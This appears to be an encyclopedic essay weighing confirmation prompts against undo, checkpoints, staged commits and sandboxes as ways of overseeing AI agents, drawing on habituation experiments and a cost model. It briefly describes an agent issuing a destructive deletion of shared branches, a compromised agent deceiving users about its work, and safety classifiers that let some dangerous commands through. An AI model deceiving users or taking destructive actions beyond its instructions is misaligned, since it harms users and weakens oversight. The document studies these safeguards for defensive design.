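# Undo, checkpoints and sandboxing as alternatives to asking for confirmation before an AI agent acts

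## What confirmation, undo, checkpoints and sandboxes each do

Undo, checkpoints and sandboxes are safeguards that let an AI agent work on a task without stopping for a person to approve each step. They would replace up-front confirmation, in which a person has to answer a question before an action runs, such as whether they really want to delete a file. Confirmation is meant to prevent mistakes. Undo, used broadly here for any operation meant to remove the effect of an action that has already run, reduces the damage from mistakes after they happen. Interface designers have long favoured undo where it was possible.

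The choice has become pressing again because AI agents now edit files, change databases, send messages and spend money, and they make mistakes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one case in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

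### How an agent acts, and where a permission prompt stops it

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. Unlike a chatbot, which just answers, an agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating this until it has finished or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a travel expense claim. The agent reads the receipts and submits the claim, and the expense system flags the hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent has no scripted response to this, but it might ask whether to look up the company's expense policy and, if told yes, use what it learns to continue.

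A tool call is one request by an agent for a program or service to do something, such as edit a file or send an email. The model itself can only produce text, so it writes out the tool's name and inputs, and the software around it runs the tool and returns the result. The model then picks its next step. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that a complex job can chain dozens of these calls.

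A permission prompt appears after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. In agents that use Anthropic's developer kit, the software first checks each request against rules that block some calls and allow others, then asks the user about the rest. Anthropic's documentation says the pause can last indefinitely, so a run left overnight may still be waiting for an answer to its first question in the morning. The user can approve the call, change it before approving, approve it and all matching calls in future, or refuse. A refusal doesn't end the run. The model receives the rejection instead of a result, and usually tries another way or reports that it couldn't proceed.

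Suppose the owner of a small shop has an agent close the monthly accounts. The agent edits a spreadsheet, runs a script it downloaded, updates customer records, emails twenty customers and pays a supplier. Some of these steps can be undone more fully than others.

The shop is invented, but similar services are on sale. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, announced in May 2026, offers to reconcile a firm's books at the end of each month inside the accounting and payment programs it already uses. The owner gives approval before anything is sent, posted or paid. A later product page, Anthropic's *Small Business*, describes that approval as the default for every workflow. An owner who trusts a workflow can let it run on its own schedule.

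### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering one permission prompt after another, a form of the habituation people develop to any dialog they see often. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch, and users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

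The 93% approval rate does not by itself show that anyone approved carelessly. If 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a user who reads every request carefully will approve 93. The approval rate doesn't measure how many bad requests get through, which is what matters. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reports a newer figure of 97% and acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of single requests. That comparison is weaker evidence of careless approval than it seems, because a plan gives a person far more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject more plans.

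In a better test from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one ordinary confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files would probably refuse more often. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so low stakes alone don't explain the fall in refusals. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts, so an independent replication would be useful.

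Some independent evidence supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers at large, but the survey asked directly about how carefully people review actions, which approval rates don't show. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when time was short.

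Even a user who reads a confirmation prompt carefully may not know what they are approving, because the prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run but not what it will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a one-line request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains, and the user can't see that code in the prompt.

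From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans start in "auto mode", in which a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into safe and risky, replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that this is better than constant clicking but pointed to the 11% that it would have let through. Users also lose some control when prompts are replaced. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied at least some of the time on frequent prompts to the user. When the agents didn't ask, they usually relied on an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust.

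An automatic reviewer still has to judge an action before it happens, with much the same information as the person it replaces, while the other safeguards take effect later.

### When each safeguard acts

Confirmation happens before the agent changes anything, so a refused action leaves nothing to repair. That is its great strength, but it also means the person has to judge the action by its expected result. They can't, for example, check the edited spreadsheet for errors, because the agent hasn't edited it yet.

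A sandbox limits an agent's actions as they run by restricting which files, programs and network addresses the agent can access. The operating system or a virtual machine usually enforces the restriction. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) proposes setting the boundaries beforehand and letting the agent work freely within them, instead of asking about each action. Sandboxes and confirmations often work together. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, has a sandbox mode, which fixes what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which fixes when it must ask. Codex keeps working inside the boundary and asks the user when a task needs to cross it. A sandbox does not separate good actions from bad ones within its boundary, so an agent with write access to a single folder can still ruin everything in that folder.

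A person can also watch the agent run and stop it, and users of Claude Code seem to do this more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This only works if the person is watching and can tell that something has gone wrong.

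A staged commit, such as a draft email, delays an action's effects. The agent prepares them out of sight, and the system releases them together after a check. In Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business*, the agent writes a marketing message and builds the list of recipients, but nothing goes out until the owner approves. The check can also be a program, such as a test that the totals in a ledger agree. When a person does the check, a staged commit includes a confirmation, but the person can review the finished message and recipient list, whereas an up-front prompt would have shown only a request to begin.

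Undo comes after the action, but somebody usually has to prepare for it in advance, typically by saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of some state to return to later. Returning a system to a checkpoint is called a rollback. Claude Code saves a file's contents before the agent edits the file, and the user can then rewind to an earlier point in the session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, checkpoints cover changes to files but not actions on remote systems such as databases and online services, so the user has to rely on permissions for those.

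Undo also has a time limit, called the recovery window, after which nobody can reverse the action. Detection latency is the time between a mistake and somebody noticing it. If it is longer than the recovery window, the checkpoint can't be used to undo the mistake.

### Restoration, compensation and external effects

"Undo" can mean either restoration or compensation. Restoration brings back the exact earlier state, as when a user replaces an edited letter with the copy saved before the edits. Compensation offsets an earlier action without erasing it, as when a seller refunds a mistaken charge. The customer's statement still shows both the charge and the refund, and the customer may have spent a week without the money.

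*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever wants to restore that state must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A system log can meet the first requirement and fail the others. For example, a log may record a setting's old value, but someone without permission to change the setting can't use the log to restore it.

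Saving and copying cannot secure the third requirement, because it concerns external effects, which are effects on people or systems outside the control of whoever would undo them. For example, people who have read a public message still know what it said after its author deletes it. Compensation is often the best available remedy. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message that follows a mistaken notification. The recipient ends up with both messages but may no longer be misled.

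An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects or acceptably compensate for them. People may disagree about what is acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi insist that having a refund or delete command does not show that it takes care of all the consequences, and that the conditions for accepting any that remain must be spelled out. Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. If a colleague has corrected a letter since the agent edited it, putting the old copy back erases those corrections. "Later work" means legitimate changes like these, which people make after the mistake and which a rollback may destroy.

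Irreversible actions currently seem to be a small part of what agents do. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically emails to customers. Claude judged each call in isolation, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file repeatedly. The count gives a corrected typo the same weight as a payment to the wrong supplier, so the irreversible 0.8% could account for much more than 0.8% of the harm.

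## The interface-design argument for undo over confirmation

If irreversible actions really are a small part of what agents do, an old argument from interface design may apply to much of the rest. Since the 1980s, designers have argued that software should usually let people act and make the action easy to undo, instead of asking whether they are sure. They had in mind people who click the buttons themselves. The argument has to be right about those people and also hold for someone supervising an agent, and the second is less obvious.

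### Where the argument comes from

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that a few programs delighted their users because they offered "direct manipulation", in which users work on a visible object, such as a page of text, instead of typing commands about it. He set out the idea in *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation* (1982). Hutchins, Hollan and Norman quote his definition in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, under which operations should be rapid, incremental and reversible, and the user should see their effect immediately. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman gave the example of a video game in which a player who steers a spaceship too far left just steers back to the right, so the game needs no error message. He thought easy reversal also made people less anxious about destroying a file.

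Jef Raskin, who created the Macintosh project at Apple, based his argument against confirmation in *The Humane Interface* (2000) on the limits of attention. People can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, and whatever they repeat often enough becomes automatic, whether they want it to or not. Brown University's notes on the book, *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, apply this to deleting a file, where answering "yes" to the prompt becomes part of the habit of deleting. A prompt that changed every time would prevent the habit, but it would also distract and annoy people, so easy undo is the better solution.

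Two shorter pieces put the case more bluntly. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a 2005 column for Microsoft's developer magazine, programming teacher David Platt said he had never seen anybody read a confirmation box, realise their error and click No. Aza Raskin, Jef's son, turned the argument into a rule for web designers in his 2007 *A List Apart* article, *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*.

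Together they give roughly this argument:

- Premise 1: People who see the same question many times start to answer it automatically, so it catches few errors.
- Premise 2: The question comes just when the person already means to go ahead, which is a bad moment to ask.
- Premise 3: Confirmation costs something on every correct action, whereas undo costs something only after an error.
- Premise 4: Undo lets people learn a program by trying things.
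- Conclusion: Where software can offer undo, it should offer it and drop the confirmation.

The argument also depends on the person noticing the error while undo is still available, which the designers mostly take for granted.

### Deleting an email under both designs

Thunderguy's 2009 blog post *Undo is better than Confirm* works through a deliberate and an accidental click on a Delete button. Gmail implements the undo design for email.

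Suppose first that the user means to delete the message. With confirmation, she clicks Delete and then clicks again in a dialog box to confirm. With undo, she clicks only once. The message moves to the trash, and a notice of the move appears with an Undo link, which she ignores. If she deletes fifty messages one by one, confirmation requires fifty extra clicks.

Now suppose she clicked Delete by accident. With confirmation, the program hasn't deleted anything yet, so if she reads the box she can cancel and there is nothing to repair. But her finger is still on the button, so she may well click the next one too. If the program relies on the confirmation and keeps no copy, the message is lost. With undo, she sees the message disappear at once and clicks the undo link. If she realises a little later, Gmail still has the message in the trash.

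Undo also helps when users don't know what they deleted. Aza Raskin once deleted the wrong event in Google Calendar, which at the time asked for confirmation but had no undo, and he couldn't tell which event it was. An Undo link would have restored it anyway.

Undo works less well than confirmation when the user doesn't notice that a message has been deleted. She won't know to click the undo link, and she may discover the loss only when she needs the message and it is no longer in the trash. A confirmation box would at least have shown her the question before the deletion.

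### Do people stop reading?

The best evidence on the first premise comes from experiments with security dialogs. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people online to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. Only "yes" worked as an answer. One line of the dialog showed how many they had dismissed, which they didn't need to know. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. Only 14% of the people with a plain dialog pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did.

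Everyone in the experiment had seen many dialogs before the change, so this result doesn't yet show that repetition was to blame. In 2014, the same team varied the number of dialogs that came before the instruction (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?*), and Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of that experiment in 2019 (*Replication*). Both teams also tested a dialog that made people swipe the mouse across the important line before they could click "yes". The table gives the share of people who followed the instruction the first time they saw it, calculated from the counts that Busse and colleagues list for both experiments.

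| Dialogs seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

With the plain dialog, the share roughly halved between one dialog and twenty in both experiments, so repetition does make people stop reading. It also happens fast. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people viewing warnings and found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at only the second exposure.

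But habituation to the dialog itself can't easily explain the top row of the table, where most people missed the instruction after seeing the plain dialog just once. They may have been in a hurry, as the task encouraged, or they may have brought the habit from other software. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which habituation to an ordinary, frequent notification carried over to a security warning that people saw only once. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) reports a similar effect among 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who were shown variants of a consent dialog and were more likely to accept the more it looked like a standard licence agreement. If habits spread like this, a designer can't keep one important confirmation effective just by making it rare, because people's reaction to it also depends on the other boxes they have clicked away.

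The swipe results suggest that a better dialog can improve confirmation but may not prevent habituation. The swipe dialog seemed immune to repetition in 2014, but in 2019 it became less effective with repetition, though it still outperformed the plain dialog. Varying a warning's appearance also seems to slow habituation without stopping it. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings less and less, though the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance varied.

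People also pay more attention when they have something to lose. In their main study, with 1,236 participants, Busse and colleagues told people to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and decline those from an unknown sender. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message they should have declined. Wrong acceptances, as a share of all choices, were 12 to 14 percentage points lower with a bonus than without one. Twenty habituating dialogs raised that share by 16 points with the plain dialog, so a bonus of at most 50 cents offset most of the effect of habit. However, the dialogs were the participants' main task, while in ordinary life they interrupt other tasks.

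### Confirmation does catch some errors

Hospital studies have found that confirmation can prevent some errors, contradicting Platt's claim that "it provides you with no safety whatsoever." Doctors who order drugs and tests by computer sometimes do it in the wrong patient's record, which is much like deleting the wrong email. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 doctors and other staff and 901,776 ordering sessions. When they opened the order screen, one group had to click to verify the patient's name, gender and age, and another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age. The odds of a wrong-patient order were 16% lower with the click and 40% lower with the typing than in a control group that did neither.

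The benefit can also last. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) reports on five emergency departments that introduced a confirmation box with a compulsory 2.5-second delay. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still 24.8% below the old rate two years later. Habit may have weakened the effect somewhat. The study was not a randomised trial, but it did compare the departments with hospital inpatients over the same period.

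The way both studies measured errors favours undo. The researchers couldn't observe wrong-patient orders directly, so they counted orders that somebody cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* explains that the measure allows ten minutes for each step. Every error counted was therefore one that the doctor had noticed and undone. Confirmation reduced errors that people were already good at undoing, but these figures don't show whether it reduced the more dangerous errors that went unnoticed.

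So the first premise holds only in a weaker form. Repetition makes confirmation much less effective, but a well-designed question still stops some errors.

### Asking at the wrong moment

A confirmation can fail because the user misreads it, as well as through habit. *Undo me!* (2000), Salon's review of Raskin's book, gives an example. The reviewer was taking the minutes of a board meeting on a Palm Pilot when a colleague asked for a copy. He meant to choose "Beam Memo" from the menu but chose "Delete Memo" by mistake. He looked at the confirmation box, but he was so intent on beaming the memo that he saw the question he expected, "Beam current memo?" He clicked OK, which deleted the minutes.

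Platt adds that a person who didn't understand a command will understand the confirmation even less. In either case, the person has already decided when the confirmation appears, and it usually gives them no new reason to reconsider.

Some designers respond by making people type something. In the game *Guild Wars*, players have to type a character's name to delete it. Aza Raskin objected that people then concentrate on the typing and still don't ask themselves whether they want to delete anything. The experiments suggest he was too pessimistic. In the 2013 dialog experiment, 73% of people noticed the changed instruction immediately if they had to retype it, and typing also worked better than clicking in the hospital trial. But in both cases people typed the information that could reveal the error. Typing a character's name may therefore stop a player from deleting the wrong character, but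 it probably won't help a player who deletes the intended character and later regrets it.

The hospital confirmations also appeared at the start of an ordering session, before the doctor had entered anything, which may be part of why they worked. It may also be possible to prevent wrong-patient orders without asking for confirmation. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of about 2.6 million orders, these errors were significantly rarer when the record displayed the patient's photograph.

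### What each design costs, and what people learn

The evidence on confirmation supports the third premise well. Doctors in the emergency departments looked at each box for 4.2 seconds on average, or 2.1 minutes per shift according to NEJM Journal Watch. The box appeared so often that preventing a single wrong-patient order took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. That may be justified for a dangerous drug, but it is obviously far too much for a deleted email. Whether confirmation is worth the time depends on how often errors happen and how much harm they do.

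Undo may take no effort from the user until something goes wrong, but somebody has to build it, and the program has to record every change. Salon's reviewer, himself a programmer, said a general undo feature was hard to build and found that even good ones had gaps. In Microsoft Word at the time, a user could copy a paragraph, cut one sentence from it, undo the cut and then paste. Word pasted only the sentence, because undo had restored the document but not the clipboard. Steven Hoober, an interface designer, avoids the difficulty by simulating undo. In *"Are You Sure?" vs. Undo* (2020), he describes marking an item for deletion and deleting it only when the user leaves the page.

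The fourth premise, that undo helps people learn, has much less evidence behind it. Platt thought the beauty of undo was that people can try an unfamiliar command knowing that a few keystrokes will repair the damage. This is very plausible, and most people who have used a word processor will recognise it. But Shneiderman based his account on talking to enthusiasts and examining the programs they liked, and he called for careful measurements to test it. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi have also objected that the same feeling of safety could make people careless.

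Few studies directly compare undo with confirmation. An ideal experiment would give one group a confirmation box and another an undo button for the same task, then count the errors left uncorrected. The dialog experiments and the hospital studies compare confirmations with each other or with no safeguard. Hoober reports from his own practice that people liked a confirmation placed next to the item but performed badly with it, and that he switched to undo, but he gives no figures. The case for undo therefore rests on good evidence that confirmation lets errors through, and on everyday experience that people catch their own slips quickly. That is probably enough to justify undo for actions like deleting emails.

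### The exceptions designers allowed

Platt and Aza Raskin wanted to get rid of all confirmation, but others made exceptions. MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 7 Safety*, from a course on interface design, generally recommends undo but accepts that significant irreversible actions may need confirmation. A reader of the Thunderguy post thought confirmation might be best before sending an email or formatting a disk, and the post's author agreed. The reader also proposed an exception for actions whose effects are hard to see, but the author replied that a program can always display a message reporting what it has done.

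Confirmation is also more tolerable when the action is rare. Even Aza Raskin conceded that typing a name to confirm is not very annoying or slow when people do it as seldom as they delete a game character.

Platt thought a well-designed system would have only one destructive operation, emptying the Recycle Bin, and he didn't want a confirmation even there. He suggested using a special action that people use for nothing else, or having the bin delete old files automatically after a set period. Other designers have also tried to reduce the number of irreversible actions before resorting to confirmation. For example, Gmail lets people "undo" sending an email by holding the message back for several seconds, as Matuschak notes in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*. This is a short staged commit rather than a true undo, since nobody can recall the message once it has gone.

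### When an agent acts

The argument so far concerns people who operate software directly. Johnson and Roberts, who worked on the Xerox Star, an early computer with a graphical interface, observed in *Direct manipulation* that direct-manipulation interfaces encourage people to think of software as a tool, whereas interfaces that use ordinary language encourage them to think of it as an assistant, agent or coworker. People now give instructions to agents in ordinary language, which weakens some of the argument's premises.

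Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. In the MIT CSAIL notes, a slip is a failure to carry out the right intention, such as clicking the wrong button, and a mistake is an error of planning or judgement. The designers' examples are nearly all slips. An agent can make something like a slip, but many of its worst errors are mistakes. The agent that issued a working command to delete branches from a shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies, had probably misunderstood the task.

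The designers took for granted that users would notice mistakes in time to undo them, which is less likely when an agent acts. A person who slips knows what they intended and usually sees straight away that something else has happened. When an agent makes a mistake, its action matches its plan, so the agent may find nothing to correct. The user would recognise the error but may be in another window or asleep, and an Undo button is much less useful to somebody who hasn't seen what happened. Shneiderman asked for operations that were incremental, immediately visible and reversible. An agent that changes forty files in a minute meets only the last of these conditions, at best.

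The premise about habit still holds, and the dialog experiments may apply better to agents' permission prompts than to "Are you sure?" boxes, because the dialogs in those experiments, like permission prompts, contained new information that people could get only by reading it. Anthropic's paid testers refused a planted dangerous command less often the more prompts they had seen, which is close to what we would expect from the experiments.

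The objection that confirmations come at the wrong time mostly doesn't apply to agents. A person who clicks Delete has already decided, and the confirmation asks them to repeat that decision. But when an agent proposes to delete something, the person hasn't decided anything yet and may first learn of the deletion from the prompt. They aren't already set on going ahead, and they know what they asked for, so they are better placed to spot a misunderstanding. This advantage of confirmation is missing from the older argument, though it only helps if the person reads the prompt and can tell from it what the command will do.

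Confirmation still takes the user's time on every correct action, and the delay is worse with an agent because the work stops until somebody answers. But undo also takes effort with an agent, even when nothing goes wrong, because the user has to inspect the result to find out whether there is anything to undo. Someone who deletes an email sees the result immediately. A user who delegates a task can at least inspect the finished work once instead of checking each action along the way.

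An agent can also learn by trying. It can edit a program, run the tests, and restore the old version if they fail, much as Shneiderman's users could see whether an action was getting them closer to their goal and change direction if it wasn't. This works where a test can detect the failure. The person using the agent learns less this way than by experimenting themselves.

A user who knows that something is wrong may still not know what to undo. Salon's reviewer heard from a man who had accidentally changed a transaction in Quicken, a personal accounting program that then had no undo. The transaction had disappeared from view but his register still balanced, and it took him several hours to discover that a credit card charge from 1999 was now dated 1909. He had made only one change, and he had made it himself. An agent closing the shop owner's monthly accounts could make the same error among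 several hundred correct entries. Undoing the last action wouldn't help, because the agent would have done a great deal since. The owner could restore the accounts to their state before the agent started, but that would discard the correct entries too.

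## Comparing the cost of asking first with the cost of undoing later

The user of an agent can check each action before it runs, or let it run, check the result and undo whatever is wrong. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls these options "pre-facto" and "post-facto" validation and argues that checking afterwards is often much easier. Which is better depends on how much effort each check takes and how many errors it catches.

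### GoEx and validation after the fact

*GoEx* argues for checking the result rather than the code that produced it, because code is hard to read. Patil and colleagues compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report, and they call their advocacy "somewhat philosophical".

Running unchecked actions is risky, so the GoEx software adds two protections, one of which is undo. To reverse a request to an online service, GoEx looks up the matching reverse request in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. GoEx aims to limit the model to one mistake for each kind of request, but that mistake could still do serious harm. Developers who want a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

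The other protection is damage confinement, which limits the harm from irreversible actions, mainly by restricting what the agent can access. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but not give it access to their bank account.

Later projects developed the undo half of the idea. *NaSh* (2025) proposed that online services supply an undo for each request and state its limits, since some undos would expire and others would reverse an action without refunding the payment for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presented YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user reviews them.

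*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that results are easier to judge than commands. It used 102 coding tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same command and a harmless tool. An AI reviewer that saw the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When the same reviewer also received a report of what the command had done in an isolated container, it blocked only 1.0% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. The reviewer was a model, so people might benefit less, but they have the same difficulty when they can't tell from a command what it will do.

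### A simple cost model

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers to compare asking about every action with asking about none. It measures every cost in time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of actions that are errors | 1% |
| c | Time to answer a prompt | 5 seconds |
| d | Share of errors a prompt catches | 20% |
| v | Time to check an action afterwards | 1 second |
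| q | Share of errors noticed and reversed in time | 90% |
| r | Cost of reversing an error | 10 minutes |
| L | Loss from an uncorrected error | Varies |

The average cost per action is then:

- Asking first: c + p(1 − d)L
- Acting and undoing: v + p[qr + (1 − q)L]

If the agent asks first, the user must answer a prompt before every action and still bears the loss from errors they miss at that point. If the agent relies on undo instead, the user must check every result, reverse the errors they notice, and bear the loss from the rest.

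Suppose the shop owner's agent makes 1,000 changes to the accounts and ten are wrong. Approving each change first takes the owner 83 minutes and stops two errors, leaving eight. Checking afterwards takes 17 minutes, and reversing nine errors takes another 90, leaving one. Counting the time lost to uncorrected errors, undo takes less time overall if each one wastes more than about 3.3 minutes. If each wastes an hour, the total is more than nine hours with asking and less than three with undo.

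But the 3.3-minute threshold oddly assumes that the owner spends ten minutes reversing errors that would waste less than ten minutes if left alone. If the owner let those small errors stand, acting first would take less of the owner's time than asking first at every value of L in this example.

Now suppose the owner never notices an error in time, so q is zero, and nothing else changes. Checking still takes 17 minutes, but all ten errors remain. Asking leaves eight, so it wastes less time overall once each error wastes more than about 33 minutes.

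Subtracting one formula from the other gives the general rule. Asking costs more than undo by:

(c − v) − pqr + p(q − d)L

Only the last term contains L. When errors do little harm, the comparison depends mostly on the time people spend answering, checking and reversing. As L grows, the last term outweighs the others, and its sign depends on whether q is larger than d, meaning whether the user is more likely to catch an error after the action than before it. Undo can be the better option even if it is unreliable. In the example, it would still be better with q at only 25%, because users catch even fewer errors at the prompt.

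None of these quantities is fixed. q falls when errors go unnoticed until the recovery window closes, and p may rise if people or agents take more risks because undo exists. The five seconds for c cover only the time spent answering. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the interruption and the delay to the task as separate costs.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, use a similar calculation for a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. The AI models they tested didn't follow this rule, and asked about as often when a question cost four times as much. This suggests that developers should build such a rule into the software around an agent rather than leave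 the decision to the model.

### What experiments suggest about d and q

More realistic values can reverse the example's conclusion. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts, so 20% is a fair guess for d with ordinary prompts. But d can be much higher. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but broke an earlier instruction. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file that contained raw invoice data, though the user had said to send only totals.

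With a conventional prompt, people stopped 45% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. With a prompt that restated the user's instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they stopped 76% but took 33.2 seconds. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work. They also refused 8% of the harmless requests under the conventional prompt. The cost model doesn't include these refusals, but at an error rate of 1% there would be about eight of them for every error.

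The 90% for q is plausible for someone who deletes the wrong email and sees it disappear, but it looks too high for much of what agents do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the tests provided. People fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In most of the tasks where they missed it, they were confident that the code was right. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls errors like these silent failures, because the action takes effect and nothing signals a need to undo it.

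More careful checking probably helps. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so a higher q may require a higher v. A better display may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent leaves of its steps. In a test with twelve people, the new design helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed one.

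The agent could check its own work instead. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo those changes. The agent reverted changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those ended in harm. It reverted nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. Reversal was therefore quite dependable, and most of the harm came from damage the agent left in place.

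Suppose q is 39%, as in the programming study, and d is 45% and c is 16.3 seconds, as with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt. If p, v and r stay the same, asking saves time on average once an uncorrected error wastes more than about six and a half hours. With their best prompt, the threshold drops to about 2.3 hours. These figures combine experiments on different tasks, so they are not estimates for any real agent. But they show that q can easily be smaller than d, in which case asking is better for errors that waste a lot of time.

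A user's chances of catching an error before and after the agent acts could both be very low if an attacker has taken control of the agent. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants perceived that a compromised agent was deceiving them. A user who relies on that agent's account of its work would have difficulty catching the error at either point.

### Errors that cause more errors

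The model treats each error as a separate event with its own loss, but an agent's errors often depend on each other. If the agent misreads the exchange rate in one invoice, it may use the wrong rate in the next forty and then pay suppliers based on those totals.

This can make undo more effective, because an owner who spots one wrong invoice may find all forty and fix them with a single rollback. It can also make undo much worse, because the agent keeps building on the error until somebody checks. The loss then depends on when the user looks, but the model treats L as fixed.

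*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing when an agent should pause for a check, so that the whole task takes the least expected time. It assumes that every step after an error is also wrong, and that the user has to find the first bad step before the agent redoes the rest. In an experiment with 48 people, these pauses reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early, but the pauses made tasks slightly slower when it came late. For a long task, a few checks of finished work along the way may therefore be better than a prompt before every action or a single check at the end.

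*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives another illustrative model, in which the harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If the basic harm is about a third of the cost of a review, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed minimizes the total cost, but if it exceeds the cost of a review, every action should be reviewed. The model appears to assume that a review catches every error, which the experiments on d contradict.

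### Losses that fall on other people

The model also adds up everyone's time as if it all belonged to one person. The shop owner saves time by skipping prompts, but if the agent emails one customer's address to another, most of the loss falls on the customer. An owner who counts only their own losses will set L too low and may save a few seconds by putting customers at risk.

GoEx has the same weakness, because its damage confinement depends on how much risk the user will accept. That is reasonable when the pizza and the money are the user's own. When somebody else is harmed, L has to include their loss, and r has to include whatever they must do to put things right.

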